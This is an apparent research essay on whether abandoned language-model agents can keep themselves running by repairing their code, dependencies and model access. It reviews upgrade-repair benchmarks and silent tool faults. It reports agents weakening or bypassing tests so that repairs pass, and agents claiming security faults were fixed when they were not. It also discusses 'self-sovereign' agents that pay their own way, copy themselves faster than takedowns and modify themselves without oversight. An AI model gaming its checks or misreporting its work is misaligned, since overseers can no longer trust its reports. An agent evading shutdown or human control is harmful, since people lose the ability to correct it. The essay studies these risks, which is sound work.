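# Can language-model agents maintain their own code, dependencies and model access?

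## What would an agent have to maintain to keep running?

Computer programs tend to stop working when nobody maintains them, even if they were written correctly and nobody attacks them. The operating system, libraries and online services they depend on change, and sooner or later a program calls something that no longer exists or now behaves differently. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) calls this "aging decay" and cites a 1994 paper by David Parnas for the idea. *Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes* (2021) gives the same explanation for scientific software, where the code often remains after the student who wrote it has left.

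An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it act through tools such as a command line. Like other software, agents eventually stop working if nothing maintains them. Most also depend on a model that runs on a company's servers, and the company eventually withdraws it. But a capable agent can write and run code, which is most of what a human maintainer does, so an agent that its owner has abandoned might be able to maintain itself and could then keep running for years. Otherwise, abandoned agents will stop working without anyone having to find them.

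### An example agent

Suppose someone builds an agent to watch public procurement notices. Each morning it fetches new notices from a government web service, has a language model pick out the ones about bridge repair, and posts a summary on a website. The ordinary code around the model, called the harness, sends it prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The harness is a few thousand lines of Python on a rented server. It needs a dozen libraries, which need further libraries. All of these are dependencies, meaning outside software that a program needs to run. The harness reaches the model over the internet, using a key for a prepaid account. The operator adds money to the account and leaves. This begins an unattended run, a period in which no person repairs, pays for or corrects the agent. Suppose the money lasts, since running out is a separate way to stop.

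*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) starts with the legal department of an aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an agent for sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew. The paper lists nine classes of failure for agents of this kind, including failures in the model, tools, credentials, schedule and output format, and the lack of a responsible owner.

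Counts of actual faults come mostly from agents still being built. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,268 bugs that developers had reported on Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Conflicting or missing dependencies caused 14.1% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 13.0% of the GitHub ones. The most common effect was a crash, at 60.6% on Stack Overflow and 47% on GitHub. An unavailable model or service accounted for less than 2% of the bugs on either site. However, developers still building an agent seldom work on it long enough to see a provider withdraw a model, so the low figure is weak evidence about agents that have been running for more than a year.

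### Forced changes and avoidable ones

For an abandoned agent it matters a good deal who controls each change.

| Part of the example agent | What changes | Can the agent avoid the change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness code | Nothing, unless the agent edits it; old bugs can still surface on new input | Yes |
| Libraries | New versions appear | Yes, by keeping the old ones |
| Python and the operating system | Support ends; the hosting company replaces old servers | For some years |
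| Procurement web service | The provider alters or removes a function | No, or only until the provider switches the old version off |
| Hosted model | The provider stops serving it | No |
| Keys, certificates, payment details | They expire | No |

The most familiar problems come from libraries. A breaking change is a change in a dependency or service that makes code written for the old version fail or behave wrongly. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes and divides the changes into two kinds. Syntactic changes alter the form of a call. For instance, the Python library pandas moved its `rolling_mean` function, and code that used the old name crashed. Behavioural changes alter the result of a call without altering its form. Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, changed the default value of one setting in a classifier,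 which in one documented case raised accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82. No error message appeared, and none would have appeared if accuracy had fallen. In one of the reviewed studies, which covered npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, 1,034 of 1,519 breaking changes were behavioural.

The operator can prevent nearly all of this by pinning, which means fixing each dependency at one version. The alternative is floating, where the installer takes the newest version within a range. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, point out that if a project pins only the libraries it names, the versions of the libraries those depend on can still change. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the tree. Libraries already on the server's disk do not update themselves, so the risk arises when something reinstalls them, for example when the agent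 moves to a new server. With a lock file, the example agent could run for a long time on the same dozen libraries and largely avoid the kind of natural decay that most programmers would think of first.

Pinning a dependency to a fixed version can leave security faults unpatched. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) examined projects that use the 500 most popular libraries in Maven, the main Java collection. More than 60% of them had pinned an outdated version when a newer, nominally compatible one was available. Upgrading would have reduced known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and introduced new ones in 3%. The paper cites as a warning the credit bureau Equifax, which left a published patch for the Apache Struts library uninstalled for over two months in 2017. Attackers used the flaw to take data on more than 140 million people.

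An unpatched security fault does not stop a program unless somebody exploits it. The procurement agent is worth attacking because it reads text from the open internet and holds a key that can spend money, and the list of published faults in its frozen libraries keeps growing. Pinning library versions avoids a fairly certain stream of small breakages but adds a risk that rises over time and is hard to quantify.

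An agent cannot pin a service that runs on someone else's machines. According to *A Web API ecosystem through feature-based reuse* (2016), the client of a web service depends on the provider's pace of change and has to do the upgrade work that the provider forces on it. The nearest substitute for pinning is to request an old version of the service by number. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) cites an analysis of 500 web services, two-thirds of which allowed this. But five of the paper's own 17 participants described switching off the old version at a fixed deadline to make users move. Other providers remove functions without warning. One study in Chen and colleagues' review found that 1,211 of 3,075 web services had removed a function without first marking it as deprecated.

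The hosted model is a service of this kind. A provider retires a model when it stops serving it, and deprecation is the notice it gives beforehand. An agent can ignore new releases of pandas, but it cannot keep calling a retired model. A lock file therefore removes most of the library problem, but the example agent must still adapt to changes in the web service, the model, the credentials and, more slowly, the server.

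### The maintenance cycle

Suppose the procurement service renames the field `closing_date` to `deadline`. The agent would have to go through the same seven steps as a human maintainer.

The agent has to notice failures. This is easy when the harness stops with an error, but if it treats a missing date as "no deadline" and carries on, the summaries will be well formed and wrong. Levy and Berger consider such silent degradation harder to deal with than outright failure. They suggest writing down in advance the conditions that a working agent meets (the sources answer, the tools return the expected fields, the output has the required structure) and checking them on a schedule. The example agent might check that most notices have a closing date.

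It then has to diagnose the fault by reading the error log, fetching a fresh response from the service and comparing it with a stored one to find the renamed field. It also has to rule out causes that need a different remedy, such as a temporary outage. Next it changes the code, preferably in a copy, and tests the copy on today's data and on saved data from earlier weeks, because a fix can introduce a regression, a fault in something that worked before. It deploys the new version by replacing the running one and restarting. It then watches the output for some days and, if it gets worse, rolls back to an earlier version known to work.

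*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes almost the same loop for agents that update themselves. Rollback undoes the agent's own mistakes, but it can't fix a fault caused by a forced change, because the earlier version was written for a service that is gone. Rolling back a bad repair only returns the agent to the original fault.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that already covers much of the cycle, a runtime for agents meant to run for months in homes, laboratories and factories. A supervisor written in ordinary code restarts a crashed agent with its stored state. If crashes continue, it waits longer between attempts, up to an hour, on the assumption that most outages end. When the same error recurs, the system sends the agent's code and the error report to a language model, installs the corrected code and saves it for later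 restarts.

In the demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counts people in a camera feed and divides by zero once the count reaches ten. When the count reached ten, the agent failed three times in four seconds. The model rewrote the code, and the count continued to 11 and 12 without a reset. The whole demonstration, which also included moving the agent to another machine, took under four minutes and cost $0.13 in model usage.

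But the user had asked for the division, and the repaired agent no longer did it. Kasnesis and colleagues write that "a repair restores liveness, not intent," and they leave it to the operator to judge whether the new code still does what it should. The procurement agent has no operator to make that judgment, and a repair that deletes the closing date from the summary would also make the error go away. The demonstration is a single run with a planted fault, and Kasnesis and colleagues report no success rates. Benchmarks of coding agents on real broken upgrades give a better idea of how often repairs succeed.

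### The repairer is part of what breaks

An agent that maintains itself relies on its model to diagnose and rewrite code, and the model can act only while the harness is running and calling it. If the harness crashes, the agent can't investigate the failure as a human programmer could after a web server crash.

If the harness crashes, the model still works on the provider's servers, but nothing sends it a prompt. If the provider retires the model or the API key expires, the harness still runs, but each call returns an error. In either case, ordinary code can do only what someone programmed in advance, such as retry, restart, or switch to a fallback model, which the harness calls when the first model does not respond. It cannot use the provider's migration guide to work out what to change. A full disk can stop the harness and also prevent it from saving a fix. Islam and colleagues note that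 the failure of an outside model or tool can bring down a whole agent.

A failure is harder to notice when the model keeps answering but answers worse, because the harness would then be relying on the degraded model to detect the decline. Levy and Berger concede that their own prototype, a language-model auditor that checks other agents, is open to the same drift, interface changes and tool failures it is supposed to detect. They propose fixed test suites, several agents that check one another, and monitoring data from the platform, but have not yet automated any of these for the auditor.

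Engineers usually handle crashes by running a simpler program outside the one that fails. In Wactorz the supervisor sits outside the agents, and on remote machines a watchdog, a small operating-system program, restarts the runtime itself. A watchdog is short, does one job and hardly ever changes, so it decays slowly. But it can only restart the runtime. If the agent deploys a faulty edit to its own start-up code and the harness crashes on every start, the watchdog will keep restarting it into the same crash for as long as the server stands. When an agent's code fails to compile, Wactorz reports it to the user instead of restarting the agent again. For the example agent, the equivalent would be a script that restores the last working copy after, say, five failed starts. Someone would have to install that script before the bad edit.

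Self-maintenance therefore depends largely on preparation. The agent needs the saved copy, the fallback model and the spare key before anything fails, and it has to act on a deprecation notice during the weeks or months when the old model is still available. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that leading coding agents already generate portions of their own harness code and configuration. These edits can fix faults, but they can also break the code the agent relies on to make repairs.

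### Does decay limit the life of an abandoned agent?

One view is that an agent will eventually stop working if nobody maintains it. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) draws a parallel with internet-connected devices, whose makers gave little thought to long-term maintenance. Firmware updates failed, certificates expired, the services behind the devices changed, and owners left them in place. The paper predicts that agents will have a harder time, because models change within weeks and physical equipment over years. A blog post, *graceful abandonment* (2026), describes the same decline in autonomous software as tokens expire and dependencies break, and adds that an abandoned system whose keys still work may keep making requests and running up costs. This is good evidence about systems that cannot repair themselves, such as a thermostat that cannot rewrite its firmware, but it does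 not settle what would happen to a program that can.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) gives the starkest version of the opposite view, that an agent with a way to pay has no natural lifespan. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and does not test this claim. It imagines agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly and no single party can switch off. Such an agent "can only go bankrupt". It freezes when its wallet is empty and revives when anybody adds funds, even decades later. But payment alone would revive it only if the services it used to buy still existed and still worked with its code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, objects that a wallet does not make an agent independent, because operators can still shut down the models or infrastructure it relies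 on.

Hu and Fangting point out that an owner also watches the agent and corrects it, which is easy to overlook. When the owner dies, this stops and drift compounds. They conclude that the agent would keep running with purposes nobody chose, but one could as easily conclude that uncorrected drift would break it. Which is likelier depends on how reliably agents carry out the maintenance cycle on themselves, repeatedly.

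Qu and colleagues give the most systematic account of an agent that would need no owner. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It must operate without real-time oversight, obtain its own resources, be able to move or copy itself between machines, and adapt its behaviour and tools as its surroundings change. They arrange the way there in four levels:

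- At Level 1 the agent uses tools and carries out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies accounts, computing and payment. Withdrawing them ends it.
- At Level 2 it pays its own way. Expected revenue over some period at least equals operating cost, E[R] ≥ C_op, where the cost includes model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on one host.
- At Level 3 it copies itself to new servers, and the line of copies survives as long as new ones start faster than others take them down, λ_spawn > λ_takedown.
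- At Level 4 it also modifies itself: it proposes changes to its strategies, tools and code, tests them, deploys them and monitors for regressions.

The procurement agent is a Level 1 agent whose sponsor has gone but whose account still has money. Natural decay affects it at this level and would also affect it at Levels 2 and 3, because money does not repair a harness and copies protect only against the loss of a server. If all the copies run the same code and call the same model, they all fail when the provider retires that model. An agent at any level therefore needs the ability that Qu and colleagues put last if it is to survive the next forced change. The procurement agent could manage with a modest form of that ability, replacing a field name or a model without developing new strategies.

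They also doubt that agents can modify themselves reliably. They argue that the mechanisms for a Level 4 agent already exist, and they cite systems that people have built for earning money. For the adaptation loop, they describe the steps but cite no system that runs them. Later in the paper, they call reliable self-modification difficult and say that updating memory, prompts or strategies without causing regressions "is still an open problem". They write that attempts at self-improvement can damage behaviour that used to work, and that a small early error can spread because agents build on their own earlier output. They do not expect larger models alone to remove these obstacles, but they still consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They do not measure how often self-modification goes wrong, and an agent that has to modify itself several times a year to keep running would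 need a low failure rate.

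## Can coding agents repair a program that a dependency upgrade has broken?

The procurement agent can use a lock file to put off library upgrades, but probably not forever, and an upgrade may break its code. Repairing the code is only one part of self-maintenance, but researchers have measured it better than the other parts because open-source projects keep public records of broken upgrades and how each one was fixed.

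### What a repair looks like

js-wacz, a small JavaScript program, uses a library called glob to list the files that match a pattern. Under version 8 of glob, the program imported a single object and called a function attached to it, `glob.sync(path)`. Version 10 offers the function under a name of its own, `globSync`, and code written for the old import fails. Dependabot, a bot that proposes dependency upgrades on GitHub, changed the version number from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. A person then rewrote the import line and the call, and made the same correction in the test file. That second change is the repair. It comes to two lines of program code, and most of the work lies in finding out what the new version offers and where the program still relies on the old one.

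In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DEPBENCH from 203 cases like this. They searched GitHub for upgrades that a bot had proposed, a person had then added to by hand, and the project had accepted, which gave 4,660 candidates. They split each candidate into the changed version numbers, the repair to the program and the changes to the tests. Then they ran the project in four states and kept the candidate only if all four gave the right result.

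| State of the project | Result needed | What this establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old dependency, old code, old tests | Pass | The project worked before the upgrade |
| New dependency, old code, new tests | Fail | Without a repair, the upgraded project fails |
| New dependency, repaired code, new tests | Pass | The developer's repair fixes the failure |
| Old dependency, repaired code, new tests | Fail | The repair does not pass unless the upgrade happens too |

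Only 4.4% of the candidate tasks passed selection, leaving 203. Of these, 68 come from JavaScript projects, 65 from Java, 40 from Go, 20 from Rust and 10 from Python, the language of the procurement agent.

The agent under test starts with the project as it stood before the upgrade and an instruction to move a dependency to a new version. All the instructions follow one template and give no hint of the repair. The agent has 60 minutes in an isolated container. It can run commands, download packages and read documentation, but it cannot open the project's own GitHub pages, which contain the answer. The new tests are held out from the agent while it works and are used to judge its repair.

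### How well agents did

Luo and colleagues tested ten configurations, each pairing one model with one coding harness.

| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 (49.3%) | 99 (48.8%) | 70 (34.5%) | 81 (39.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 (43.3%) | not run | 84 (41.4%) | 79 (38.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 (28.1%) | not run | 57 (28.1%) | 53 (26.1%) |

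The best configuration, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 100 tasks. All ten configurations failed on the same 65. The 95% interval for the best score runs from 42.5% to 56.1%, so its one-task lead over Codex is not meaningful, but the gap between Copilot CLI and Claude Code with the same model is too large to be chance. The choice of harness can make a difference of 30 tasks. All four harnesses are products for writing code, while the procurement agent's harness only has to handle notices. The same model would probably do worse in it than in any of the four unless the operator had also given it good tools for searching and editing files.

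The success rate also varied by programming language. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 solved 38 of the 65 Java tasks but only 27 of the 68 JavaScript tasks. It solved six of the ten Python tasks, but ten tasks are too few to conclude much about the example agent.

Two language models labelled the 1,262 failed runs, and a third settled their disagreements. The counts are approximate because the first two agreed only moderately (a Cohen's κ of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A run could receive several labels. The most common, at 36.5% of failed runs, was incomplete migration, in which the agent changed some of the affected code and missed the rest. In 31.5% the adapted code ran but behaved wrongly, and in 28.6% the agent blamed the wrong cause. Agents ran out of time in 14.8% and made no effective upgrade in 12.2%. In 71 runs, or 5.6%, they weakened or bypassed tests. Held-out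 tests limit the benefit of doing that in a benchmark, but an agent alone on a server has only tests it can edit, so weakening one would let a bad repair through.

### A type change carried part of the way

One of the incomplete migrations is of renoglaab, a Go program that uses a client library for GitLab, a code-hosting service. Between versions 0.161.1 and 1.2.0, the library changed merge request and pipeline IDs from `int` to `int64`. Go treats these as different types and will not compile code that mixes them. The change therefore spreads from the function that fetches an ID to its wrapper, then to the helper that collects the IDs into a list, and then to any code that reads the list.

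Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, changed the wrapper to `int64` but left the helper converting the numbers back to `int` and returning a list of `int` values. Both repairs failed because the held-out test compares the result with a list of `int64` values.

Luo and colleagues treat this as a typical incomplete repair, but the library's migration guide, which they quote, lets users either adopt `int64` in their own code or convert the numbers to `int`. On a 64-bit server the two types hold the same range of values, so the agents' version would probably have run correctly for years. The held-out test measured whether the agents had made the same choice as the project's maintainers. It is hard to tell how many of the other failures are of this kind, but 49.3% is probably somewhat too low as an estimate of how often the programs would have kept running.

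### Code that compiles and means something else

The ArcadeDB database uses a library called TinkerPop to handle queries in the Gremlin language. Version 3.8.0 of the library changed its arithmetic, so adding one to the largest 64-bit integer now raises an overflow error, whereas ArcadeDB's test for version 3.7.4 expected a number. The upgrade also needs some ordinary code changes, including one for an exception type the library no longer has. An agent can make those changes and get the project to compile while the database still answers some queries differently from what the new tests require.

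Codex and Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 both wrote or modified an override inside ArcadeDB that kept the old arithmetic. They failed because the held-out test passes only if the new arithmetic raises an error. The mistake was reasonable, since the agents could see the old test, which the upgraded project would fail unless they restored the old arithmetic. To avoid the mistake, they would have had to read TinkerPop's upgrade guide, which lists the new behaviour as a deliberate change, and then decide that the old test was out of date.

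In the glob case, the failure points to the line that needs changing. In the GitLab case, the compiler reports every mismatch until someone adds a conversion. The Gremlin case gives no such signal, because both versions of the arithmetic are valid code and the choice between them depends on what the database is supposed to do. An owner could quickly decide, but an abandoned agent would have to guess, and it would tend to choose the old behaviour if that is what all its saved tests record. For the procurement agent, this might be harmless or even right, since nobody has asked for anything new.

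Tasks were harder when the upgrade changed several things at once. All four GPT-5.5 configurations failed on 29 of the 55 tasks whose test changes mixed corrections, additions and removals, but on only 8 of the 47 tasks whose test changes affected just the test data or set-up.

### A page of instructions

After studying the failures, Luo and colleagues wrote DepUpgrader, a short set of instructions for the agent. Under these instructions, the agent first confirms that the new version is installed and reads the documentation for that version or the installed code. It then records each old usage with its replacement and the evidence for it, searches the whole project for the old usages, and changes only what the upgrade affects. After the last edit, it runs the relevant tests and searches again for any remaining old usages.

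With these instructions, Copilot CLI solved 115 tasks instead of 100 (a relative gain of 15.0%), and Codex solved 105 instead of 99 (6.1%). Codex's gain could easily be luck, since each configuration had only one baseline run. Copilot CLI's gain also deserves some caution, because the instructions were based on failures on the same 203 tasks and nobody has tried them on new ones. Still, they take almost no effort to add, and the procurement agent's operator could have put a page like this into its prompt before leaving.

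### How the score relates to ordinary upgrades

Every DEPBENCH task comes from an upgrade where a bot changed the version number and a person had to step in because that was not enough. The benchmark excludes upgrades where the project could merge the bot's proposal unchanged, so the 49% success rate is weak evidence about the average upgrade. The benchmark also leaves out some hard cases, because it contains only upgrades that somebody eventually completed.

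Most upgrades break nothing in a given program. Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues (2026), in *VulnBump*, cite a study of Java libraries in which 20.1% of non-major upgrades contained a breaking change but only 7.9% of the sampled client programs would have broken. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) notes that many of the upgrades bots propose are small, and examines whether a cheap check could identify the ones that need an expensive repair agent. Such a check would save money for an agent running on a prepaid account.

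VulnBump gives the best figures on a more ordinary mix of upgrades. Most of the team works for Snyk, which sells security scanners. Each of the 307 tasks calls for an upgrade that removes known security faults from one of 43 real projects. A task counts as passed if the dependencies install, a new scan no longer detects the faults, the project builds, and every test that passed before still passes. Installing the version that Snyk recommends, without a model, was enough for 46.9% of the tasks. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 5.5. The last column covers the tasks for which installing the recommended version was not enough.

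| Method | All 307 upgrades | The 163 that needed more than a new version number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version number only | 46.9% | 0% |
| Claude Code on its own | 59.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code with Snyk's scan and recommended version | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Snyk's own repair agent | 90.2% | 82.2% |

The comparison favours Snyk, whose scanner is used both to select the tasks and to score the results. The third row is the closest match to DEPBENCH, because in both the agent knows which version to install, and its 61.3% is not far above DEPBENCH's 49.3%. Some of the difference may come from the newer model, and some from the tests. VulnBump relies on each project's existing tests, and a repair that preserves outdated behaviour, like the Gremlin override, could pass them.

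Claude Code on its own failed 124 upgrades. The fault was still present in 107 of these, and in 70 of the 107 the agent had reported it fixed. That is bad for security and for anyone relying on the agent's reports, but a program that keeps its old library usually keeps running. Without the security scan, each of the three agents passes between 92.8% and 93.8% of the tasks. The other 6 or 7 attempts in 100 left a project that no longer installed, built or passed its tests. Rolling back to the saved copy would undo most of that damage, provided the agent noticed it.

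Large upgrades remain difficult. On upgrades that crossed a major version, Claude Code passed 42% on its own and 61% with the scan, while Snyk's agent passed 81%. All three agents failed on 23 upgrades, most of which were moves to new versions of large Java web frameworks such as Spring.

DEPBENCH gave each configuration one attempt per task, but a real agent could try again. For 138 of the 203 tasks (68%), at least one of the ten configurations succeeded, which gives a rough idea of what several attempts with different models might achieve. The agent would still have to recognise a successful attempt without the held-out tests.

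Luo and colleagues tested three models, which are not open-weight and are no longer the newest. They used later models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, only to label the failures. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models, so the scores probably understate what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

### From single patches to reusable repairs in Java

Work on Java gives some idea of how fast agents have improved. *BUMP* (2024) collected 571 upgrades that reliably break a project's build, drawn from 153 Java projects. *Byam* (2025) tested language models on 103 of the 243 upgrades that failed because the code no longer compiled. It left out those that no edit to the Java code could fix, such as the 78 that needed a different version of Java. The remaining breakages were fairly small: three-quarters had between one and five compiler errors. Even so, *Agentic Generation of AST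 Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the models repaired no more than 27% of them.

Reyes and colleagues then built BigBag, which gives the agent a harder task. The agent writes a small separate program that finds the outdated usages in the project's code and rewrites them, instead of editing the project directly. For example, version 2.0 of the library snakeyaml no longer allowed a certain object to be created without settings, so the agent wrote a program that finds every place where the code does this and inserts the missing argument. Such a program works on the code's syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds when it reads the text, and can in principle repair any project that the same upgrade has broken.

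BigBag was tested on 157 BUMP upgrades using four models, each with two different libraries for rewriting syntax trees. The headline fix rate of 78.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the simpler library, counts only the repair programs that compiled. Gemini produced 84 of those and 66 worked, so it repaired 42% of all 157 upgrades. Gemini often replaced text directly instead of using the required library. BigBag rejects such output whether or not it fixes the project, and some of the rest failed only for that reason.

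The other models did much worse. DeepSeek-v3.2, an open-weight model, wrote a repair program that compiled for 148 of the 157 upgrades, but only 29 of those programs fixed the project. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open-weight model, fixed two projects at best. Most of their programs rewrote the wrong code or missed places that needed rewriting. Gemini's runs cost about $2,600 in total, or roughly $8 for each of its 314 attempts.

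The Java results rise from 27% in 2025 to 42% for BigBag and 62% on the Java part of DEPBENCH, where Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 40 of 65 tasks. The tasks and rules differ each time, so these figures don't measure a rate of improvement. But I doubt that easier tasks explain the rise, because BigBag's format was more restrictive than a plain patch and DEPBENCH added behavioural tests that the agents could not see.

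In one of BigBag's worst failures, a project jumped from version 3.2.1 of the database tool flyway to version 9.15.0, across six major versions and 1,551 breaking changes. Reyes and colleagues describe this jump as too extreme for even the best agents. Another failed upgrade produced 271 compiler errors. The longer the procurement agent keeps its libraries frozen, the more its eventual upgrade will resemble these. It could move through the versions one at a time, but each repair would then build on the one before.

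An agent might avoid some of this work by finding and running a repair program that someone else has already written for the same upgrade. Reyes and colleagues tested this by applying 16 of Gemini's successful repair programs, unchanged, to 129 other projects that the same upgrades had broken. The programs fixed 43, or a third. Success depended on whether all the projects used the library in the same way. Two upgrades of a Java validation library mostly required replacing an old package name with a new one, and the repair programs fixed 16 of the 20 projects they were applied to. In 72 of the 86 failures, the program ran but found nothing to change, because it was based on one project's code and the other project called the same function in a different way. In the other 14, it changed too much and caused a new error.

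### Do models know which version they are writing for?

A model learns about a library from code and documentation written for many versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models distinguish between versions, using 29 releases of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared functions that stayed the same across releases with functions that were added, removed or changed. GPT-5.5, the model behind the best DEPBENCH scores, averaged 92.3 out of 100 on the stable functions and 86.1 on the changing ones. The gap was widest for the latest releases. When a model had to write out a function's parameters from memory, generally 6% to 14% of its answers belonged to a different version.

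Telling the model which version it was writing for did not help, but adding a description of the function it needed raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that models use documentation well when they have it. They may be right, but the description also told the model what the missing call was supposed to do, which would help with any function, old or new.

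They tested the models in one step with no tools, arguing that even an agent writes most of its code from memory and looks something up only when it notices a gap. A model that does not know a function has changed has no reason to check. The agents in DEPBENCH did have a reason, because the instruction told them that a dependency was about to change. With GPT-5.5, they inspected the installed library's code or interface in 151 to 178 of the 203 runs, depending on the harness. The installed code is always the right version, so it is more reliable than the model's memory.

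The agents looked at outside documentation less often, and it is less clear that this hurt them. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 consulted documentation or release notes in only 18 runs, compared with 97 for Codex with the same model, yet they solved almost the same number of tasks. The installed code gives an agent enough information to deal with a renamed function. For a change like the one in Gremlin, the code shows what the library now does, but an agent can learn only from the upgrade guide that the maintainers intended the change. I therefore expect documentation to matter mainly for changes in behaviour, although the published counts do not separate these from renamed functions.

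Having the documentation does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave models the details of 270 recent changes in Python libraries and asked for a short working example of each. Of the examples that tried to use the new function, 42.55% ran when the model had only a description of the change, and 66.36% ran when it had the full documentation. Asking the model to reason first and then check its own answer raised the rate by about 11 points. The models tested, among them CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are old, and current ones would surely do better. They also got no error message when they used a function wrongly, whereas an agent that runs its code does.

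### An upgrade that passed its checks

All of these scores depend on tests, and a program can pass its tests and still fail with real users. This happened at Spotify in 2026. The company runs nearly 3,000 services and has used an automated system for years to change code across all of them. Spotify's engineers wrote in *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) that any moderately complex migration still took a lot of human work. By September 2026 that had changed. Tyson Singer reported in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that the system also handles more complex changes made by agents, including a Java migration across the company's backend services that took three days. The system automatically merges the vast majority of its changes once they pass safety checks.

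Singer, who heads technology and platforms at Spotify, also disclosed that during the year one automated dependency upgrade had passed those checks, failed in production and affected users. The account leaves out the date, the library's name and whether an AI agent or the older automation had made the change. Without a count of successful upgrades, this single incident does not give a failure rate. But it happened at a company with far better tests and monitoring than an abandoned agent is likely to have.

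Spotify is strengthening its safeguards and rollback, and it now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the service, when someone can respond. The procurement agent could have safeguards and rollback if its operator had set them up, but it has no such team. It would have to write its own tests before each upgrade, and the evidence for that approach is discouraging. Pasiunaite and colleagues cite a tool that generates tests meant to pass before an upgrade and fail after a harmful one. At best, its tests caught 30.3% of the breaking upgrades in BUMP, and nearly all of those were crashes, which the agent would probably have noticed anyway.

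## Can an agent notice a fault in itself and repair the program it is running on?

In the upgrade benchmarks, the instructions for every task named a dependency and its new version, so the agent knew that something was about to break and where to look. The procurement agent gets no such instructions. It has to notice from its own results that something has gone wrong, find the cause in a running system, and then replace code that it is running on.

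### Errors and silent faults

If the procurement service switches off an old address, the next request fails and ordinary error handling can catch it. But if the service changes its category code for bridge repair, a search with the old code may return an empty list marked as a success. The agent would then report that there were no new notices. Since some mornings there really are none, the empty list alone would not reveal the fault.

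*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) directly compared how agents respond to tool errors and to wrong values. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, using tools for jobs such as managing files, booking travel and trading shares. In most trials, the test software interfered with one tool call, so that it either returned an error (a timeout, a missing tool or a parameter name the tool no longer accepted) or succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number 20 to 60% off. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly, so some of that 58.8% is probably false alarms.

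Kraishan added a line to the prompt for two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, asking the agent to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. The agents caught no more wrong values than before (59.6% with the line, 60.6% without). All six models tested are at least a year old, but model quality is not the only difficulty, because a wrong reply may contain no sign that it is wrong.

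*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in a commercial people-search service. A search for the job level `vp` at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people, while `vice_president` found none. When the search gave the size range as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit. Every reply had a success status. Twelve models answered ordinary questions that led them into faults like these. They detected the fault in 12% of cases, repaired it in none, and in 41% told the user that no such records existed. These are hard cases, because Li and colleagues chose parameters whose accepted values the documentation did not fully list. All four authors have ties to Monid, the company that sells access to the services they tested.

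In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) took the decision away from the model. Their agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, using a service that silently mishandled the request. After each search, the harness sent two more searches and checked the arithmetic. For the procurement agent, the counts of bridge notices that close in December and those that do not must add up to the count of all bridge notices. If the service ignores the date, the sum is twice the total. The table gives the average for seven open-weight models when the service was faulty.

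| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| No check | 74.0% |
| The model receives a warning | 70.1% |
| The model receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The harness withholds the number | 1.7% |

After a warning, the agents expressed less confidence, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they usually still gave the wrong number. Newer models had the same weakness. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs without the check and in 0.5% of runs when the harness withheld the number.

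Dip and colleagues say that their system mostly reports that it cannot determine the count. Withholding a number does not repair the fault, but for an agent that maintains itself, it turns a silent fault into an error, which agents handle much better. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that agents report a failure honestly when the tool's reply marks it as one, and that invented values come largely from unmarked failures. However, somebody has to write the checks in advance, and the checks miss faults that leave the arithmetic consistent. For example, the sums would still agree if the procurement service lost a third of its notices.

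### Finding and fixing faults in live systems

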